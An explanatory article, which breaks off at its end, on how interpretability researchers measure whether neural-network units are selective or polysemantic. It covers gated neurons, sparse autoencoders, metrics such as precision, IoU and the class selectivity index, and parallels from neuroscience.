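# Feature Selectivity and Polysemanticity in Neural Networks

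## Units, activations and features

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of this work starts with single *units*, internal components that each respond to an input with one number. A unit is *selective* for a property to the extent that its response separates inputs that have the property from inputs that lack it. A unit that responds to several unrelated properties is *polysemantic*. A unit can look perfectly selective on one collection of inputs and turn out to be polysemantic on a larger one, so the two are easy to confuse.

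*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a well-known candidate for a unit that represents a single feature. The network learned only to predict the next character of product reviews, without sentiment labels. One of its units nevertheless took clearly different values after positive and negative film reviews. A single threshold on that unit classified IMDB reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 91.87 percent for a strong supervised classifier of the time and 94.09 percent for the best semi-supervised system. A classifier that used all the network's units was only 0.58 percentage points more accurate than the single threshold.

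The accuracy figure shows that this unit's value correlates with the sentiment label on film reviews, which is a narrower claim than that the unit detects sentiment. The test set contains only film reviews, so it cannot show whether the unit also responds to something in other text, such as recipes or court rulings. It also cannot separate sentiment from vocabulary that nearly always accompanies it. And the rest of the network may not use the unit's value, even if an outside observer can read the sentiment from it.

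A unit can also appear selective by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that common interpretability methods have the same weakness and can produce plausible explanations even of networks whose weights are still random. If 4,096 units each sort 100 labelled reviews no better than a coin toss, each has a probability of about 0.0018 of getting 65 or more right, so on average about seven will do so. A researcher who reports only the best one will appear to have found a detector. Chance cannot explain 92 percent accuracy on the many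 thousands of reviews in the IMDB test, but it could explain a result based on a few dozen examples.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each *neuron* in the layer multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* on that input. With ReLU, if the incoming numbers are 2 and 1, a neuron with weights 1.5 and −1 has a sum of 2 and an activation of 2. A neuron with weights −1 and 1 has a sum of −1, so its activation is 0. Because training sets the weights and engineers don't assign each neuron a role, researchers have to look for that role afterwards.

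For each input, the activations of a layer's neurons are the coordinates of a point in the layer's *activation space*, which has one axis per neuron. A layer of 1,000 neurons has a 1,000-dimensional activation space. A *direction* is a vector in this space, usually of length one, and the reading along it is the dot product of that vector with the activations. For example, if a layer of two neurons has activations 3 and 4, the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the reading along (0.8, −0.6) is 0. Each direction gives one number per input, so each is a unit, and there are infinitely many of them.

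Researchers usually give neurons special attention because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's axis separately (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This makes those axes mathematically different from all the other directions in the layer, and researchers say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*. That is a reason to look at neurons first, but it does not guarantee that anything meaningful lines up with them.

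### How a transformer's neurons read and write

Current language models are almost all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. Every layer adds two things to this vector. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms the vector at each position by itself. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with rescaling steps left out:

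h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. No operation in the stream singles out particular axes, so its coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

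In a transformer, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP block. Each neuron has an input vector and an output vector. It reads from the residual stream by taking the stream's dot product with its input vector, and writes to the stream by adding its output vector multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, stress that the output vector is fixed and only the multiplier changes from one input to the next. A neuron can therefore add or subtract different amounts of that vector, but it cannot add one vector for French text and a different vector for chess.

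Subtraction matters because many recent models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use *gated* neurons. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, such a neuron reads along two vectors instead of one, a gate vector and a linear input vector. In the common SwiGLU variety the activation is

activation = Swish(gate reading) × linear reading

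where Swish(z) is z divided by (1 + e^−z). Swish stays close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Roughly speaking, the gate decides whether the neuron is active and the linear reading decides the sign. A few values show how this plays out:

| Gate reading | Linear reading | Swish(gate) | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 3.93 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | 3.93 | −7.86 |
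| −6 | 2 | −0.015 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |

The last row is easy to misread because Swish dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, so a nearly closed gate reverses the sign. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons where this effect was clear.

A gated neuron can thus be strongly active in either sign, and researchers call the two signs its *poles*, as inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The two poles may respond to largely unrelated inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest activations, around +2.8, come on code with comparison operators and on formal text about positive and negative signs. Its lowest come on expressions of time, with −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817" and −3.49 on "for many years". Other neurons act through only one pole. In *Returning to the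 Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only on negative activations, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both the linear input vector and the output vector doesn't change the neuron's effect. The choice between counting poles and counting neurons matters more, because it can change whether a unit is classed as polysemantic. Cammarata counts poles in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Under that method, the neuron that responds to minus signs at one pole and to "until" at the other counts as two monosemantic units instead of one polysemantic unit.

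The direction a neuron outputs can also differ from the direction it detects, so the text that activates a neuron only partly describes what it does. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. They found many neurons in the early-middle layers that add more of the direction they detect, while neurons that remove it are more common in later layers. Other neurons output a direction unlike either of their input directions.

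### Rival senses of "feature"

A *feature* is what a unit supposedly detects, but researchers use the word in several ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the notion central yet elusive.

In ordinary talk, a feature is often a human concept, such as "dog" or "sarcasm". Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a reusable piece of information that one can identify across contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, but the word "bank" is not, because it may refer to the side of a river or a business.

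In an older machine learning usage, a feature is a property of the input. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write a feature as a function that assigns a value to each input x. For example, the feature "is written in French" might have the value 1 for a French text and 0 for any other.

Many interpretability papers use "feature" for something inside the network, typically a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues do too, but they allow other geometric structures. They also require that the structure's activation predicts a concept and that changing it changes the model's behaviour in matters related to that concept.

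Bereska and Gavves's definition of a feature relies least on human categories. They define features as the basic elements a network computes with, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors and which people may have no word for. They point to adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too slight for a person to notice that still alter a network's answer. Some researchers take these as evidence that networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive.

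What counts as a mistake depends on which of these senses of "feature" is used. A researcher might find a direction along which French texts score high and report a "French feature". If a feature is a property of the input, the report could be wrong, because the direction might track accented letters and Portuguese texts might score just as high. If the feature is the direction itself, the same discovery shows only that the feature has a bad name. Claims about what a unit responds to are easier to test when *feature* means the property of the input that the network represents and *feature direction* means the vector along which the network stores that property's value. Whether a neuron lies along a feature direction must be determined by experiment.

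### The linear representation hypothesis

Talk of feature directions assumes that features have directions. This assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Shi and colleagues state it as

h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ

Here h(x) is the vector of activations on input x, ρⱼ(x) is the value of feature j, and wⱼ is the direction for feature j. For example, if x is a French text that mentions a dog, the French and dog features might have value 1 and all others 0. Then h(x) is roughly the French direction plus the dog direction. If the hypothesis holds, one can estimate how strongly a feature is present by projecting h(x) onto its direction, and push the model towards the feature by adding more of that direction.

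The hypothesis is contested. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts have linear directions, from a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of all concepts. Considerable evidence supports the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a single direction often changes behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence against the strong version, including nonlinear interactions between features, algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations, and features that occupy several interacting subspaces. A single line may also not be enough to represent the days of the week, because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. This cycle fits naturally on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation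 in some settings.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

If features have directions that do not line up with neurons, someone has to find the directions. The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns from the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the numbers in z as the weights. Training typically minimises

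‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises having many or large entries in z, and the constant λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is a *latent*. It gives one number per input, so it is a unit like any other, and whether it matches a feature of the original network is again something to test. Papers often call latents "features" outright, which hides the question.

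*Ablation* tests whether a unit, such as a candidate found by an SAE, matters. The researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how the output changes. The choice between zero and the average can matter a lot. If a neuron's activation is near 5 on every input, later layers have adapted to that constant, and setting it to zero disturbs them even if the neuron carries no information. Researchers can also ablate many activations at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised its prediction loss by 2.9 percent. This is strong evidence that the weak activations contribute little to prediction, but it doesn't show what any of the strong ones mean.

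### From single-concept neurons to doubt

Early results suggested that individual neurons were the right place to look for features. In 2012, Le and colleagues reported a neuron selective for faces in a network that had learned from unlabelled images. Soon afterwards, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers inspecting text networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2017, Bau and colleagues systematically compared units in image networks with a labelled set of visual concepts and found that many units matched a concept.

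Other neurons did not fit any single label. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, even if they are a natural unit of computation. Cammarata notes that in the small language model used to reach that conclusion, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the human rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

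The leading explanation of polysemanticity was superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting feature directions overlap. Shone and Dunlap add that researchers also moved away from neurons because representations seemed to change from layer to layer and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. From 2023, much of the field worked with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. In the autumn of 2026, two pairs of researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early: Cammarata and Tigges, both at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

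## What it means for a unit to be selective

Whether researchers gave up on neurons too early depends partly on what they require of a neuron before calling it a feature detector. A unit fires on an input when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, which may be zero or much higher. Its *hit rate*, which many papers call recall or sensitivity, is the probability that it fires when the feature is present. Its *precision* is the probability that the feature is present when it fires.

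Hit rate and precision can differ greatly when the feature is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of texts mention chess, and that a unit fires on 90 percent of those texts and on 1 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 mention chess, and the unit fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 99 of the other 9,900. The unit's hit rate is 90 percent, but only 90 of its 189 firings involve chess, so its precision is about 48 percent.

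In general, if p is the share of inputs with the feature (the *base rate*), H the hit rate and F the rate of firing on other inputs, then

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

With H = 0.9 and F = 0.01, precision is 99 percent if half the texts mention chess and about 8 percent if one in a thousand does. The unit responds to any given text the same way in both cases, so the difference in precision comes from the mix of texts.

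The mix of text in the test corpus can determine which neurons a study counts as selective. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built primarily for Tamil, classes a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages. Half the passages in its test corpus are in Tamil script. A neuron that is four times as likely to reach its highest activations on a Tamil token as on any other token would have about 16 of its top 20 activations on Tamil in this corpus, so it would just qualify. In a corpus that is 1 percent Tamil, the same neuron would have fewer than one on average. *Agaram 2.5B* therefore limits its claim to the sampled corpus.

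### The class selectivity index

A widely used measure avoids thresholds by comparing averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied image classifiers, where every input belongs to one labelled class. For each unit they computed the average activation on each class and then

selectivity index = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

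Here μmax is the unit's highest average for any class, and μrest is its mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

If the chess unit outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its averages are 0.9 and 0.01, and the index is 0.89/0.91, or about 0.98. A unit can therefore have a nearly perfect index and precision below one half, because the index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, not on the base rate. The effect is larger with many classes. An index of 0.9 means the unit's average on its preferred class is 19 times its average elsewhere. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, the other 999 would still supply about 98 percent of the unit's total activation.

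The index also assumes that activations are never negative, as with ReLU. A gated neuron with averages of 2 and −1 would get an index of 3, which has no meaning on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morcos and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. For example, if ten classes are equally common and a unit's activation is always 1 for the first class, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10, its index is only (10 − 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.33, even though its activation identifies the class exactly. A unit that fires for only one class has an index of 1, but when it is inactive, the class could be any of the other nine.

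*Mutual information* captures this difference by measuring how much, on average, knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The unit with ten levels carries 3.32 bits about the class, and the single-class unit carries 0.47 bits. Class selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class.

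### What the other measures reward

The table shows several measures for the chess unit, first with chess in 1 percent of texts and then in half of them.

| Measure | Chess in 1% of texts | Chess in 50% of texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Accuracy | 0.989 | 0.945 |
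| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Intersection over union | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that a random input with the feature activates the unit more than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. It measures ranking across all thresholds and does not depend on the base rate. Accuracy is almost useless for rare features. In the first column, a unit that never fired would have 99 percent accuracy for chess, slightly higher than this unit's. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, so it is high only when both are high.

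*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of inputs where the unit fires and the feature is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied it to regions of images, using a dataset labelled with about 1,200 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Each unit they studied applies the same weights at every position in an image, which produces a map of activations. For each unit, they set a threshold that only 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset exceeded. They then computed the IoU between the region above the threshold and the region with each label, and called the unit a detector for any concept that scored above 0.04.

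An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. Two regions of the same size reach it when about 8 percent of each overlaps with the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that few units pass even this cut-off in ResNet, the most interpretable of the networks tested. But the method also makes high scores hard to reach. Because a unit's region covers 0.5 percent of positions, its IoU with a concept that fills 5 percent of them can't be much above 0.1, however well the unit tracks the concept. As a control, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of a layer with 256 units, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so arbitrary directions in the layer don't pass the cut-off as often as its units do.

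A unit can also score badly because its feature isn't among the labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its dataset of concepts.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six pictures to illustrate the problem of how well these measures identify the right description of a unit. The pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the dogs and the cat.

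| Proposed feature | Hit rate | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Hit rate alone cannot tell "pet" from the narrower "dog", and precision alone cannot tell "pet" from the broader "animal". (The table uses the usual names. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's firing, which swaps the terms "precision" and "recall".)

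They turned this into two tests for 18 measures. One test randomly deleted half of a unit's correct positive labels, and the other added random positive labels until there were twice as many. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual form of AUC handled extra labels well, but it fell noticeably for only 53 percent of units when half the positive labels were missing. Most of the failures came from rare features.

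AUC can make a polysemantic unit look selective for a single feature. If dogs and cars each appear in 1 percent of images and a unit fires on every dog and car image and no others, its AUC for dogs is 0.995. The AUC is this high because cars make up too little of the dog-free images to affect the ranking much. But the unit's precision for dogs is 0.50.

Some studies of language models already use measures that handle rare features better. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a neuron's response and scores the ranking by average precision, which is close to the area under the precision-recall curve. Other measures don't use inputs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compares a neuron's output vector with the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary and checks whether the similarity is concentrated on a few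 of them. This measures only the neuron's output, so it can't establish which inputs the neuron responds to.

### One unit, several verdicts

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied several measures to the same units of the image classifier AlexNet. Unit 1199 in the layer fc6 looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. An earlier study required only 0.75 to call a unit an "object detector". The unit's class selectivity index is 0.92.

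However, the dataset contains 1,241 Monarch images, so those 59 are only about 5 percent of the total. Lowering the threshold to zero raises the hit rate to 94 percent, but then the unit fires on more than 120,000 images, of which about 1 percent show Monarchs. No threshold gives both a high hit rate and high precision.

This was one of the better units. In the next layer, fc7, Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units and found 1,487 with an index above 0.9, but only 14 with precision above 0.9 on their top 60 images. They also measured the share of a class's images that activated a unit more strongly than any image from another class. The highest share for any unit was 8 percent. They concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors.

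Monarchs make up only 0.17 percent of the images, so even if a unit fired on every Monarch and on just 1 percent of the other images, 85 percent of its firings would be wrong. Low precision at a low threshold is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a poor detector. The 8 percent figure is stronger evidence because it depends on how the strongest responses rank, but it applies only to Monarchs as a class. Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If one of these features were a certain pattern of orange and black, the unit could be an excellent detector of that pattern even though it detects Monarchs poorly.

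They also examined the three units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three other network versions. None reached a precision of 0.75, and one scored zero. The two measures may disagree partly because the IoU scores used labelled image regions, while the precision scores used whole photographs from ImageNet. But a researcher could not have detected the disagreement from the IoU ranking alone.

Measures also disagree about language models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had given top scores. On average, the neuron fired on 64 percent of the inputs that matched its description, and the description covered 50 percent of the inputs on which the neuron fired. The F1 scores, which combine these two rates, were almost uncorrelated with the GPT-4 scores (−0.1).

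### Sparseness, invariance and importance

A unit can be sparse, meaning inactive on most inputs, without being selective. A unit that fires on a random 1 percent of texts is very sparse, but its precision for chess is only the share of all texts that mention chess. A unit that fires on all English text and nothing else is perfectly selective for English, but in a mostly English corpus it is active on most inputs.

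*Invariance* means that a unit's response stays much the same while everything except the feature changes. Neuroscientists have described "concept cells" that are both selective and invariant. Such a cell responds to one particular object largely regardless of how it looks (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). A unit that responds only to faces seen from the front is selective for faces but not invariant to viewpoint, so its hit rate for faces is low even though its precision may be perfect.

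Inspecting only the inputs that activate a unit cannot reveal the relevant inputs that it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore had language models write new texts with the same properties as the texts that activate a latent. Many easily interpreted latents often failed to fire on the new texts, even though human raters confirmed that these texts resembled the originals.

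Selectivity also differs from importance, since the rest of the network may not use a selective unit's output. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much ablating it harmed the network's performance.

### What neuroscience supplied

Neuroscientists measured selectivity long before anyone looked for it in artificial networks. Morcos and colleagues adapted their index from the tuning indices that neuroscientists use to express how strongly a cell prefers one stimulus to others. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that researchers adopted a related assumption along with the method: that a neuron with a clear preference is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does.

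Neuroscientists had already begun to question the "neuron doctrine", which holds that single neurons are the functional units of the nervous system and that each is activated by a particular feature of the world. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery in 1959 that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places became the standard example. Barrett and colleagues attribute the focus on single cells partly to the limits of recording technology. They note that later work found that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a lot of information about the task, especially when researchers analyse them together. On the population view, the meaning lies in the joint activity of many cells.

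*Mixed selectivity* connects the two views. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, reported that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex are tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. The mixture can be linear, in which case the effects of the variables simply add up, or nonlinear, in which case the effect of one variable depends on another. Three invented neurons show the difference, with firing rates for an animal that sees picture A or B while doing task 1 or 2:

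| Neuron | A, task 1 | B, task 1 | A, task 2 | B, task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely selective for the picture | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

An experimenter who used only task 1 would find the three neurons identical, each clearly preferring A. Averaged over both tasks, the nonlinear neuron responds equally to A and B, so its selectivity index for the picture is zero. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, conclude more generally that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed ones tested in too few conditions.

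Nonlinear mixing can let a later neuron make distinctions it otherwise couldn't. Suppose the later neuron should fire for A in task 1 and for B in task 2, but not for the other two combinations. For each of the first two neurons in the table, the responses to the two wanted combinations have the same sum as the responses to the two unwanted ones (12 and 12, or 17 and 17). Any weighted sum of such neurons also has this property, so it can't be above a threshold for both wanted combinations and below it for both unwanted ones. The nonlinear neuron's response is enough on its own to separate the wanted combinations from the unwanted ones.

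It is less certain how common such neurons are. Vaccari and colleagues describe mixed selectivity as widespread in the cortex, but *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas it covers.

The count also depends on which variables the researcher considers. A well-known example is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a cell in the human brain that responds to the actress. The same recordings fit two descriptions of this cell. Vaccari and colleagues mention it as a rare case of high selectivity for a single feature. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* presents it as a case of nonlinear mixed selectivity, because it responds to a combination of properties such as "actress" and "blonde-haired" but not to any of them alone.

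### Selective for what, on which inputs, above what threshold

Dravid and colleagues show how much a neuron's apparent selectivity depends on the inputs used to test it. They took two neurons that both activated on JavaScript in a broad collection of text and used each to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several programming languages. For each neuron, they selected the functions with the highest activations until they had as many tokens as the JavaScript portion contained. One neuron achieved an F1 score of 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, and seemed to respond to web-programming syntax more broadly. This difference is easy to miss on general text because most passages are not code.

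A unit is selective for a feature, on a given set of inputs and at a given threshold, to the extent that it fires more often on inputs that have the feature than on inputs that lack it. For the negative pole of a gated neuron, firing means that the activation falls below a negative threshold.

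## What it means for a unit to be polysemantic

A unit is polysemantic if it is selective for two or more unrelated features, such as dogs and cars. A unit that responds to one coherent feature is *monosemantic*.

Applying this definition requires deciding whether the inputs that activate the unit share one feature or have several, and, if several, whether those features are related. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. It has one meaning if the categories are as broad as "mammal", and two if they are species. Measures of selectivity can rule out "mammal" if the unit doesn't respond to horses and whales. But "cat or dog", which sounds like two features, and "common furry pet", which sounds like one, might fit about equally well.

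Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on how many examples someone looks at. Dravid and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.4 the images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. Fewer neurons passed this test as the number of images rose from 2 to 50, although the pass rates began to level off at around 20. Almost any two images have something in common, so a small sample makes most neurons look monosemantic.

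### Cats, lipstick and windmills

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts looks clearly polysemantic, because no everyday category contains both and little else. But it might be detecting a visual feature they share, a pair of round, shiny spots side by side (eyes on the cat, headlights on the car). If so, the neuron should also respond to owls and binoculars, and respond less to a cat with its eyes shut. If these predictions fail, "cat faces and car fronts" is the better description, even though it is a list.

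Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, looked for polysemantic neurons among the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and cropped each image to the part that mattered for the activation. Neuron 1929 responded to lipstick and wild boars, neuron 1381 to printed letters and orcas, and neuron 915 to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Other neurons responded to things that were more closely related, such as neuron 1506, which responded to white spots on either dark round objects or birds' wings.

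To find these neurons automatically, they used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, its *embedding*, and similar images tend to get similar embeddings. They sorted each neuron's images into two groups by embedding. For a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, the two groups were much more uniform than the whole set.

Neuron 271 shows where this method goes wrong. It seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills in one group and the dogs in the other, so the neuron looks polysemantic. But if the triangular shape activates it, the neuron has one meaning, even though CLIP and people separate windmills from dogs.

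### Meaning that changes with strength

A unit may also respond to different things at different strengths. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran labelled news articles through the language model Llama-3.2-3B. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output, not hidden units of an MLP block. Technology stories that produced mid-range activations in unit 1525 were typically about microprocessors. Those near the top of the range mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the bottom included sport and world news.

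Haider and colleagues assign each class of text a range of a unit's activations instead of the whole unit. If the unit's activations on a class have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the range is μ ± 2.5σ. They tested the ranges by trying to remove a model's ability to handle one class while preserving its ability to handle the others. They compared always setting the chosen units to zero with doing so only when the activation fell within the range for that class.

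| Model and task | Method | Change in accuracy on the target class | Change on the other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 14 types of article | Always zero | −81 points | −15 points |
| GPT-2, 14 types of article | Zero within the range | −78 points | −1.5 points |
| Llama, 4 types of news | Always zero | −93 points | −66 points |
| Llama, 4 types of news | Zero within the range | −94 points | −48 points |

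The ranges worked well in GPT-2, but in Llama the other classes still lost almost half their accuracy, which suggests that the ranges overlap a lot. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean covers nearly all of a class's activations, and often many from other classes. If another class has the same spread and a mean two standard deviations higher, about 69 percent of its activations fall within the range.

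The claim that most important units are polysemantic is weaker. It relies on a test that counts a unit as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30 percent of units for more than one class. By this test, over 60 percent of GPT-2's top units for one kind of film review were also top units for the other. But a unit that is highly active on every text would also pass, even though it may carry no information about either class.

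A unit that responds to different topics at different activation strengths may still represent only one feature. A thermometer reads low in snow and high in hot soup, but it measures only temperature. Similarly, the order of topics in unit 1525, from sport through microprocessors to subscription plans, could come from one graded feature, such as how commercial a story is. To show that the unit is polysemantic, a researcher would have to rule out any such feature.

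### Scoring polysemanticity by clustering

Several groups have turned the informal test, which is to look at a unit's top examples and see whether they fall into separate groups, into a formula. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, begin with the embeddings of the top examples. The average cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings is the unit's *clarity*. To measure polysemanticity, an algorithm sorts the examples into two groups and adds up the embeddings in each. If the sums are s₁ and s₂, then

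polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

The score is 0 if the two sums point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. (The general formula allows more groups, but they always used two.)

The researchers checked the scores against people's judgements. Paid participants saw a neuron's 20 top image patches and reported whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The researchers also included sets with known answers, some made by mixing the images of two clear neurons, and dropped participants who did badly on these. The scores correlated with the human answers at above 0.74 and predicted them better than clarity did.

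Agreement with people is useful, but the formula always splits the examples into two groups, even if there is only one theme, and ignores how many examples each group has. Four invented units illustrate these limitations. Their embeddings lie in a plane, so a single angle describes each embedding.

| Angles of the top examples | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −20°, −20°, 20°, 20° | 0.84 | 0.23 |
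| −30°, −10°, 10°, 30° | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 15 examples at 0° and 15 at 90° | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 29 examples at 0° and 1 at 90° | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The top row has two tight groups and the second has an even spread, but they get the same score. In the last row, one stray image gives an otherwise uniform unit the highest score in the table. Real embeddings are noisier than this, so an outlier would rarely have such a large effect, but a high score alone isn't enough to tell whether a unit has two themes or one theme and an outlier.

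Average scores are also easy to misread. Dreyer and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, and the average score fell from 91.5 to 67.0 percent in ResNet34. The 91.5 percent means that the two halves of a typical neuron's examples pointed in quite different directions, not that 91.5 percent of the neurons were polysemantic. In VGG-13, the same penalty had almost no effect on the average score (83.3 to 83.2 percent).

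Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to rule out groups that arise by chance. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most and let an algorithm choose between two and five groups. Their Polysemanticity Index combines three scores:

- S measures how well separated the groups are. For each patch it compares the average distance to its own group with the distance to the nearest other group.
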